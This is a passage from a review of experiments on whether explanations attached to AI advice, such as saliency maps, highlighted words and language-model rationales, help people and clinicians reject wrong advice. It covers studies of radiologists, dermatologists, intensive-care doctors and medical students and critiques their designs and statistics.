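Each law group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one of them may be a mistake. The result also did not carry over to visual puzzles in a separate experiment with 100 people. There, participants who read a language model's reasons followed 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Those who saw a list of the program's probabilities for each answer recovered from 37.5%, although the differences between the groups were not significant. Perhaps readers can compare a written argument more easily with a written question than with a pattern of shapes. But different language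 models wrote the reasons for the two tasks, so the task may not explain the difference in results.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) also found a benefit. In 2019, the researchers asked 4,302 people to each say whether one sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal, and took the majority vote of three people. Some people saw a program's prediction, and some also saw the words it was based on, such as "normal" and "clear".

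Explanations raised accuracy, mainly on the sentences that most people got wrong without help. For these, naming the words the program relied on raised the share of correct majority votes from 76.4% to 88.9% when the program was right, and from 25% to 50% when it was wrong. Deference to the program cannot explain the second improvement. Genc and colleagues point out that the program sometimes based a wrong "abnormal" on words such as "left" or "canal". A person with no medical training can see that "left" is not a sign of disease, so the explanation showed that the advice was weak.

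Only 184 of the 1,048 results in this analysis concerned sentences that most people had first got wrong, and the program was wrong on only some of those. The researchers inferred people's first opinions from a separate group that received no advice, so they never observed anyone changing their mind. Their figures show a significant benefit from explanations only when the program's confidence was low, yet they conclude that explanations help most when it is confident.

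### Making people decide first

If people accept wrong advice because they never think about the case themselves, a designer can require them to think about it. Cognitive forcing techniques interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by making users commit to an answer before they see the program's. Zana Buçinca and two co-authors reported in 2021 that such techniques reduced overreliance but that people disliked them. Mishra and colleagues also describe cognitive forcing as reducing overreliance but requiring more effort.

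In the third apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated each price before they saw the model and again afterwards. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, the fraction of the way a person moves towards the model's prediction. Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one.

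But people who saw the model's numbers corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people who had already looked at an apartment by themselves were more likely to notice its odd layout before the numbers distracted them. This comparison is between experiments, not randomly assigned groups, so it is weaker evidence than their other results.

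Deciding first can also make people stick to a wrong answer. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to a different answer from the program. The trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* also had to agree on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of the AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, the rate of underreliance rose to 64.5%. Strong teams were especially prone to this.

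Whether to make people decide first therefore depends on which error is more common and does more harm. A novice using an accurate program may lose more by keeping her own wrong answers than she gains by catching the program's mistakes.

### What paid strangers can tell us about professionals

Experiments with members of the public are good at isolating cause and effect because researchers can recruit hundreds of participants, assign displays at random, and include as much wrong advice as they need. Some of these experiments use tasks that need no expertise. Almost anyone can tell whether a beer review is favourable, yet people accepted more wrong advice about beer reviews when it came with highlighted words. A lack of professional knowledge therefore cannot be the only reason explanations fail to expose errors.

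*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific. Everyone read the same short training material, then judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. A language model gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. The advice came with written reasons, highlighted words, both or neither.

| Wrong answers on cases where the program was wrong | Tutors | Prolific participants |
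|---|---|---|
| No advice | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Advice only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Advice with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |

Written reasons increased overreliance in the two groups combined, but highlighted words did not. The tutors accepted wrong advice less often overall, but written reasons seem to have affected them at least as much as the other group. Both groups got about half of the wrong-advice cases wrong when working without advice, so many of the errors that Chen and colleagues count as overreliance would have happened anyway.

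The Prolific participants were also more accurate across all conditions (74.7% against 71.2%), because they deferred more to a program that was usually right. The tutors were 22 on average and did no better than the other participants when working alone. They are therefore a poor stand-in for experts such as radiologists with 20 years of practice, who know far more than the public about the cases they judge.

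Researchers sometimes exclude people whose knowledge might have made a difference, or cases that are unclear. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers and appraisers because they might have scored too high to leave room for improvement. Bansal and colleagues left out ambiguous reviews because they needed a clear right answer to score decisions, although professionals often want advice on ambiguous cases.

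Experimenters also choose what share of the advice is wrong. It was 16% for the reviews, 40% for Cohen and colleagues' law questions and 50% for the fact-checking claims. People who see a mistake every few cases, and learn about it at once, have good reason to stay alert. A professional whose program errs once in 50 cases may stop checking its advice, so these experiments could understate overreliance at work. They could also overstate it, because a participant who accepts a wrong answer loses a few cents, while a physician may harm a patient and be held responsible.

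Another difference is how long people used the programs. Participants spent an average of 13 minutes on the beer and book reviews and about 30 on the fact-checking task. The trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel*, who had on average three years of competitive experience, spent whole matches with their programs. Their error rate on questions they answered with their AI teammates fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. The critical-care experts whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed said that explanations mattered less once they knew a program well, but a half-hour task is too short to test this.

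## Experiments with clinicians shown image and feature explanations

Clinicians should be harder to mislead than members of the public, because they can compare a program's reasons with what they know about the disease. Researchers have tested this mainly with vignette studies, in which participants make decisions about written or pictured cases rather than their own patients. This lets experimenters include wrong advice, which would be unethical to give deliberately to a physician treating a real patient.

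### A model biased on purpose

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) nine cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), two cases came without advice, to show how well the clinicians did alone.

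In other cases, a model rated the likelihood of each disease from the chest X-ray. The researchers trained some models to be reasonably accurate and others to be biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. One group of clinicians also saw an explanation, a saliency map laid over the X-ray as a heat map. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians were in this group and 231 were in the group without explanations. The experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023 in 13 American states.

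The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the changes in accuracy from a baseline of about 73%.

| Advice | Explanation | Change in accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | about 73% |
| Normal model | None | +2.9 points | about 76% |
| Normal model | Heat map | +4.4 points | about 77% |
| Biased model | None | −11.3 points | about 62% |
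| Biased model | Heat map | No recovery from the drop | |

The biased model lowered accuracy much more than the normal model raised it. By these figures, a program without heat maps would lower accuracy overall if it behaved like the biased model in more than about one case in five.

The heat maps did not undo this harm, even though they showed what was wrong. Bones lose density with age, and the maps for the biased model highlighted bones instead of lungs. In one case, the patient did not have pneumonia and the map highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To benefit from the map, a clinician had to know that the colours showed which areas had most influenced the model's rating, notice that these areas were outside the lungs, conclude that the rating was worthless, and diagnose the patient without it. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand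 both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

The result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This safeguard works only if clinicians recognise faulty logic when they review it.

### Explanations that match the advice and explanations that do not

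Faulty explanations can sometimes help, and in *Fool Me Once?* Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) worked out when they do. Their 85 participants were medical students and doctors trained to read chest X-rays, most of whom were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, a program suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone, with a saliency map, with a written rationale or with both.

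Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation full of mistakes can reveal that the advice is wrong, but it makes correct advice look doubtful. A medically sound explanation helps when the advice is right but makes wrong advice more convincing.

Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. However, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9% when the quality of the map did not match the quality of the advice. When the two did match, a map and a written rationale together raised accuracy by 6.3% compared with no explanation and by 4.5% compared with a map alone, so a matching map alone raised it by only about 2%. Written rationales on their own made people accept more wrong advice. The net effect of explanations depends on how often a program's explanations are wrong when its advice is wrong.

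The Michigan maps should have revealed the error. Kayser and colleagues may have got more use out of their maps because they asked participants after every case how much the explanation had helped them decide whether the program was right, partly to make them engage with the explanations. They also doubled the pay of the top fifth of participants. Without the question and the bonus, a clinician may not look at a map for long.

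On average, participants ranked the program with saliency maps last of the four, slightly below the program that gave no explanation. They also judged it to be 17% less accurate than the program with written rationales, although all four programs used the same model.

A designer who wants clinicians to accept explanations might try to remove the implausible ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in a program that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The explanation lists the ten factors with the most weight, including combinations such as a blood sugar reading together with an earlier insulin dose. The weights come from fitting a simple formula to the model's output, with a penalty for weights that conflict with medical guidelines. Three specialists reviewed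 the results until the results agreed with medical common sense.

With this program, junior clinicians chose insulin doses significantly more accurately, while senior clinicians hardly changed. Both groups became more confident. The penalty changed only the explanation, not the model that recommends the dose. If the model reaches a dose in a medically absurd way, the penalty makes the explanation look more sensible, and the doctor loses a clue that the dose may be wrong.

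### Specialists reading images

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists, most with more than ten years of experience, to decide from photographs of 18 faces which of five genetic syndromes, if any, each person had. The geneticists answered alone, then saw a model's prediction and answered again. Thirteen of them also saw a saliency map and a score for how much the eyes, nose and mouth contributed to the prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on a third of them.

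| Net change per photograph after seeing the model's output | Prediction only (18 people) | Prediction with saliency map (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, model right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| Correct answers, model wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
| Confidence, model right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Confidence, model wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

When the model was wrong, the maps seem to have made the geneticists a little less sure of themselves, as a good explanation should, but both groups changed about one in five of their correct answers to wrong ones. With 13 people in one group and 18 in the other, the small differences between the columns may well be due to chance.

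Other experiments with specialists also found little benefit from saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not significant.

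Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians. Of these, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box drawn around part of the image, combined with a written report. Across all the types of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. With so few physicians, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

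Boxes and example images can also have different effects on people. Between April and September 2022, 220 American physicians (132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine) each read eight chest X-rays with simulated advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the program had found the two images similar.

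| | Box on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physician correct, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes made physicians significantly more accurate when the advice was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Physicians also accepted both right and wrong advice faster when it came with a box. A box may save time by showing the physician where to look, but she may then spend less time looking elsewhere.

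No group in this experiment received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can compare the two kinds of explanation but cannot show whether either is better than none. Physicians also did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and some of the roughly three in four who were wrong after wrong advice might have been wrong without it. Radiologists prepared the boxes and examples by hand to imitate a good program, so physicians did not see the output of a post-hoc method.

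### Reasons for choosing a drug

Treatment decisions are harder to score than diagnoses because several drugs may be reasonable. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) studied how clinicians choose antidepressants, often by trial and error. They recruited 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, with a median of ten years' experience prescribing these drugs.

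Each clinician chose a drug for each of 17 patient descriptions. Five descriptions came without advice, and 12 came with recommendations that the researchers had invented, a third of which were wrong. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that clinicians would not form a view of one model's accuracy. Five specialists had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0), and clinicians received the score of the drug they chose.

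Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some with a placebo explanation, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Others came with four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or with rules of thumb from two specialists, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone who cannot sleep. Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice.

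| Explanation | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores overall, and right advice did not raise them significantly. Features were the only type of explanation with which clinicians given wrong advice scored significantly below the 0.357 they achieved alone. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations are not enough to prevent overreliance and can make it worse. The second conclusion has weaker support, because the 95% confidence intervals for wrong advice with features (0.214–0.310) and without any explanation (0.250–0.345) overlap widely. Clinicians given wrong advice scored highest when it was explained with rules of thumb, but that difference could also be due to chance.

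The clinicians lost more by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. Someone who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, almost twice what clinicians scored with advice (0.356). But the recommendations were correct by construction, because the researchers took them from the specialists' preferred choices. Experienced psychiatrists scored only 0.357 against a panel of five colleagues, so many of their "wrong" choices may be defensible ones that the panel did not share.

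Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. More familiar clinicians had lower scores, but they were more confident and rated the recommendations as more useful.

### Reasons for a dose in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, also found that doctors' ratings did not predict their behaviour well. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

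The doctors saw some patients without advice. For others, they saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, a program's suggested doses, or the suggested doses with reasons. The researchers measured how far each kind of information moved prescriptions from the doses doctors chose for the same patient without advice.

| Information shown | Shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
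|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Program's suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| Program's suggestion with reasons | 85 | 0.05 |

The program's suggestion shifted doctors' prescriptions significantly, but adding reasons did not shift them further. Doctors rated the usefulness of the reasons at about 2 out of 5, and those who found them more useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely.

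The kind of explanation may partly account for this. The program sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. Its explanation listed the five features in which the patient was closest to the group's average. This explains why the program put the patient in that group, but not why the group should receive that dose. Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues also propose that the suggested dose alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

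There is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis, so the experiment could measure how much doctors changed their doses but not whether the changes were correct. We can't tell whether the shift of 90 ml per hour would have helped patients, or whether a doctor who resisted it was using good judgement or being stubborn.

### Wrong advice, bare advice and expertise

Several of these experiments included both wrong advice and a condition in which clinicians saw the advice without an explanation.

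| Task | Clinicians | Wrong advice | Advice also shown without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 457 | Yes, from biased models | Yes |
| Findings on chest X-rays, four displays | 85 | 30% of cases | Yes |
| Chest X-rays with boxes or examples | 220 | 2 of 8 cases | No |
| Genetic syndromes | 31 | A third of cases | Yes |
| Antidepressants | 220 | A third of recommendations | Yes |
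| Sepsis doses | 86 | No agreed right answer | Yes |

In the experiments on respiratory failure, genetic syndromes and antidepressants, explanations did not measurably reduce the harm of wrong advice. The chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues had the most hopeful result, because people could sometimes use a visibly poor map to judge the advice, particularly when the map came with a written rationale.

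Expertise did not consistently protect clinicians from bad advice. The geneticists were specialists judging conditions they knew, yet wrong predictions still led them to miss one answer in five. In the sepsis experiment, years of experience made almost no difference to how closely doctors followed the program. In the chest X-ray experiment with boxes, radiologists rated right advice as more useful than wrong advice by a wider margin than other physicians did, so they noticed some difference in its quality.

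*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) examined how clinicians' experience was related to their reliance on a program that gave advice without explanations. In the study, 223 dermatologists, with 15 years of experience on average, classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing the program's advice. More experienced dermatologists relied on the program less.

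When a dermatologist was wrong at first and the program was right, she switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When she was right and the program was wrong, she kept her answer in 487 of 569 cases. Advice corrected 139 decisions and made 82 wrong, a net gain of about 1% of all decisions. The dermatologists kept a wrong answer 1,245 times despite right advice, so underreliance caused far more errors than overreliance. Experience that makes a doctor doubt all advice protects her from a poor program but also deprives her of much of the benefit of a good one.

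Physicians rejected bad advice in an experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. In the records of 6,928 patients, their AI program's recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the program. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time.

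These physicians evidently knew enough to overrule a program that was wrong about two-thirds of the time. Comparing their score with the program's does not show that its advice helped them.

### What vignettes leave out

Doctors treating sepsis can give some fluid, watch the patient's blood pressure and change the dose an hour later, but in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues they chose a dose on a screen and moved on to the next patient. Vignettes therefore remove a way to test advice without relying on explanations. A hospital physician who doubts a diagnosis of pneumonia can also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. The Michigan clinicians had to decide from the case they were given, so their 11-point loss may overstate the harm a biased model would do on a ward where physicians use these checks.

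Vignettes also leave out the pressures that keep physicians from checking a program's advice. An online participant can usually study a case without interruption, while a physician on a night shift may have several sick patients waiting. Vignette participants also have no responsibility for a real patient, which might make a physician examine the advice more carefully, or might make her reluctant to overrule the program because she would have to defend herself if the patient did badly.

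*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic experiment in a simulation suite. Physicians assessed six patients with sepsis by reviewing their data and examining a mannequin, and then an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked them for a prescription. The program gave safe or unsafe advice with explanations. Other doctors had reviewed the researchers' classification of the advice beforehand and agreed with it 93% of the time. Sepsis has no single correct dose, but doctors can still agree that some doses are dangerous, so this kind of test can measure overreliance where the dose experiment could not.

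In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation with six scenarios, physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the program's suggestion. Their first prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same information. Physicians whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation.

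## Experiments with explanations written by language models

The clinicians in the experiments above mostly saw maps, boxes and lists of features. A language model can write a paragraph of medical reasoning for any diagnosis, and the paragraph is just as fluent when the diagnosis is wrong. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how these written rationales affect medical decisions, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group reported that rationales have both benefits and harms for lay people, while another reported that they help radiologists notice a model's mistakes.

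### Moles and rashes

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with the same four displays. In the first, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Every participant received advice that was right for ten photographs and wrong for two.

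The advice was a prediction and a confidence figure. One group saw only these. The other groups also saw a saliency map, a set of similar photographs with the same label, or a rationale written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images. The rationale was a post-hoc explanation, because a separate neural network made the prediction and GPT-4V then supplied reasons for it.

| Display | Change in accuracy, advice right | Change in accuracy, advice wrong | Overall change |
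|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays rank in the same order in every column, so the display that helped people most when the advice was right also hurt them most when it was wrong. The overall gains did not differ significantly between displays, but wrong advice hurt people significantly more when it came with a written rationale than when they saw only the prediction (p = 0.035).

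Across all displays, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Most of the gain came from photographs of ordinary moles, on which accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those rose by only about 1 point. For someone deciding whether to see a doctor, missing a melanoma is worse than a false alarm, so the average overstates how useful the program was.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations. GPT-4V rarely invented a feature, but it often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case the network misclassified a dysplastic nevus, an irregular but benign mole, as melanoma. The rationale included the words "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person who checked the photograph might well have agreed and taken this as confirmation of melanoma, without knowing that benign moles can be uneven too.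 People also gained more from written rationales than from maps or similar photographs when the dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions, such as eczema and the rash of Lyme disease, with no patient history, and typed their three most likely diagnoses. The program was right in about 79% of cases. Working alone, the physicians listed the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases and among their three in 16.1%. With the program, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

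Physicians gained 17.7 points on their first diagnosis with a written rationale and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When the program was wrong, no display changed their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues concluded that physicians' expertise let them resist its errors. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, where Xu works. Zewe also reports, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians caught the program's errors and did best without explanations.

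### How far could the physicians' accuracy fall?

The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time unaided, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points. Only about half of them gave an unaided answer first, and each saw two or three cases with wrong advice, for roughly 190 decisions in all. If they were right as often in these cases as in the others, they had about 22 right answers that wrong advice could change, or five or six for each of the four displays. The lay participants started at about 70%, so their accuracy had far more room to fall.

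Accuracy also misses one kind of reliance. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the program's wrong diagnosis, her score is zero both times, even though she followed bad advice.

The physicians did not rely heavily on good advice either. After seeing the program's output, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, although the program was right in 79% of cases, so they put its right answer first in at most about 42% of the cases where it had one. They were more willing to include it lower down, since the right diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time. Physicians who seldom put a program's answer first will seldom be misled by it, whether or not they can tell when it is wrong.

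Xu and colleagues tried to allow for the difficulty of the task by also giving it to 320 medical students. The students relied on the program more than the physicians did, and a larger share of them were "deferential", meaning that they got every case wrong in which the program was wrong. This is a fairer comparison than the one with lay people. But a physician who ignored the program and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 70–80% chance of getting all two or three such cases wrong, and so counting as deferential. A student who knows less would be even more likely to count as deferential, even if they relied on the program no more than the physician did.

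The same problem affects another of their results. Deferential lay people were less accurate before seeing any advice (65.8% against 72.5%), and the gap was wider among physicians. Xu and colleagues conclude that the users who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but people who know less are more likely to err anyway on the two cases where the program was wrong, so some of the gap comes from how deference was defined.

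The written rationales did have one benefit, in that physicians who were more accurate also tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without the program). A physician whose confidence follows her accuracy can better judge when to refer a patient to a specialist.

### Medical students choosing drugs

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, chose participants whose accuracy could fall further. Their 257 medical students, in the fourth to sixth years of training at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, had answered 61.7% of a first set of exam questions correctly. Each then answered 15 more questions about prescribing. In one, they had to choose which of five drugs to give first to a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack and had abnormal blood fats.

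The students divided 100 points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that was right on 73.4% of the questions, and divided the points again. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw a paragraph of reasons. "Accuracy" here means the share of points a student gave to the right drug the second time, and students earned more when that share was higher.

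| | Without rationale | With rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Recommendation wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The rationales raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average, because the recommendation was usually right. Wrong recommendations did a lot of harm even without a rationale. Students who first favoured the right drug and then saw a wrong recommendation put 35.7% of their points on the right drug without a rationale and 21.3% with one. Students who started with a wrong drug and then saw a right recommendation put 74.6% of their points on the right drug without a rationale and 88.4% with one, a gain almost as large as the first group's loss.

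Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 for the same 257 students and the same number of decisions. These figures do not fit the average gain of 3.2 points that it also reports, because with advice that is right 73.4% of the time they would produce a gain of about 1.9. The figures of 6.3 and 4.9 do produce the 3.3 points reported alongside them, so they are probably the ones to use. The versions also disagree about the 14.4-point loss, which one attributes to students whose first choice was right and the other to students who were unsure of their first choice.

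Khanna and colleagues also used how far a student moved her points to calculate how accurate she must have believed the program to be. Suppose she starts with 30 points on a drug and a program that is right 73% of the time recommends it. By the rules of probability, she should end with about 82. If she ends with 90, she is treating the program as if it were right 84% of the time.

When the program was right, students with rationales behaved on average as though it were 88.2% accurate, which the paper presents as an overestimate of 15.2 points. Students without rationales behaved as though it were 83.9% accurate, so the rationales accounted for only 4.3 points of the overestimate. When the program was wrong, the figures were 79.2% with rationales and 75.8% without, so both groups gave wrong recommendations somewhat less weight than right ones.

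For half of the students, the program named two drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%, instead of recommending one. Khanna and colleagues expected the probabilities to make students more careful. But when the program was wrong, adding a rationale reduced the share of points students gave the right drug by 6.6 percentage points in this format, compared with 3.1 when it named a single drug. They describe this as uncertainty making the harm worse. Even so, after wrong advice with a rationale, students who saw probabilities still gave the right drug a larger share (11.6%) than those who saw a single drug (7.3%), possibly because the second drug listed was sometimes the right one. The share was highest (18.2%) among students who saw probabilities without a rationale.

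Competent but uncertain students gained 3.6 points from a rationale when the program was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. At the program's actual accuracy, the net effect was a small loss. Khanna and colleagues therefore suggest giving explanations mainly to less competent users, or only when the program is very confident. They value explaining mainly to less competent users at $2.59 billion a year, against $1.82 billion for explaining everything to everyone. These figures are unreliable as forecasts because they extrapolate from the exam answers of students at one hospital to 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 per error.

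### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few lines about the patient and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, typed a diagnosis.

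One group worked without advice. The others saw GPT-4's response to one of three instructions. A standard instruction asked only for a diagnosis, another asked for a list of possible diagnoses with an explanation of each, and a third asked the model to explain its diagnosis step by step. The researchers did not correct the model's errors.

| | Standard answer | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasons |
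|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no advice | +5.0 points (not significant) | +2.5 points (not significant) | +12.2 points |
| Followed right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
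| Followed wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists with step-by-step reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasons helped them recognise and correct the model's mistakes, but the rates at which they followed wrong diagnoses do not support this. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw step-by-step reasons (189 words) or the standard answer (63 words). The step-by-step group was better at rejecting errors only when compared with the group that saw lists.

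Some of the 7.2-point difference arose because the model was right in 16 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and in 15 when it gave the standard answer. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the extra correct case could account for up to about 4.5 points. The actual contribution is smaller, because radiologists who saw the standard answer would have solved that case some of the time anyway.

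Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first kept only the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong under all three instructions. On these, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the standard answer, and the difference was not significant. This test is weak because it uses fewer cases and scores near 90% leave little room for improvement. They then used a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right, and radiologists still scored higher with step-by-step reasons (p = 0.016). When the model adjusted instead for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the standard answer was about the same size but no longer significant (p = 0.081).

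The standard answer also gave reasons, although the paper sometimes describes it as a bare diagnosis. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass behind a long-blind eye and tumours in her liver. The standard answer listed these findings and concluded that a cancer, possibly a melanoma, had spread from the eye. The step-by-step answer diagnosed melanoma in its first sentence and then gave six reasons. The experiment therefore mostly compares a short rationale with a long one, and cannot show what happens when radiologists get no reasons.

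The radiologists seem to have paid little attention to whether step-by-step reasons were correct. They followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasons for it contained errors and 90.8% when they did not. Errors in the standard answer's short explanation made them more cautious, although the diagnosis was correct. When a correct diagnosis came with a flawed explanation, step-by-step reasons raised accuracy because the radiologists overlooked the errors in them.

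Lists gave the worst results. In the case of the woman with the eye tumour, the list of five diagnoses omitted melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages a physician from thinking of a sixth. They cite earlier psychological research in which people failed to notice branches missing from a diagram of possible causes. But the model's first choice was also wrong more often with lists, in seven cases compared with five for the standard answer. The wrong cases were not necessarily the same in both formats, and some may have been ones that radiologists get wrong without help.

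In none of the groups did radiologists do better than the model by itself, so the experiment found no complementary performance.

### Trials of misleading rationales

Two other trials compared correct and incorrect explanations but did not test advice without explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to work without help, with correct explanations from a language model or with misleading ones. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the test had 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination.

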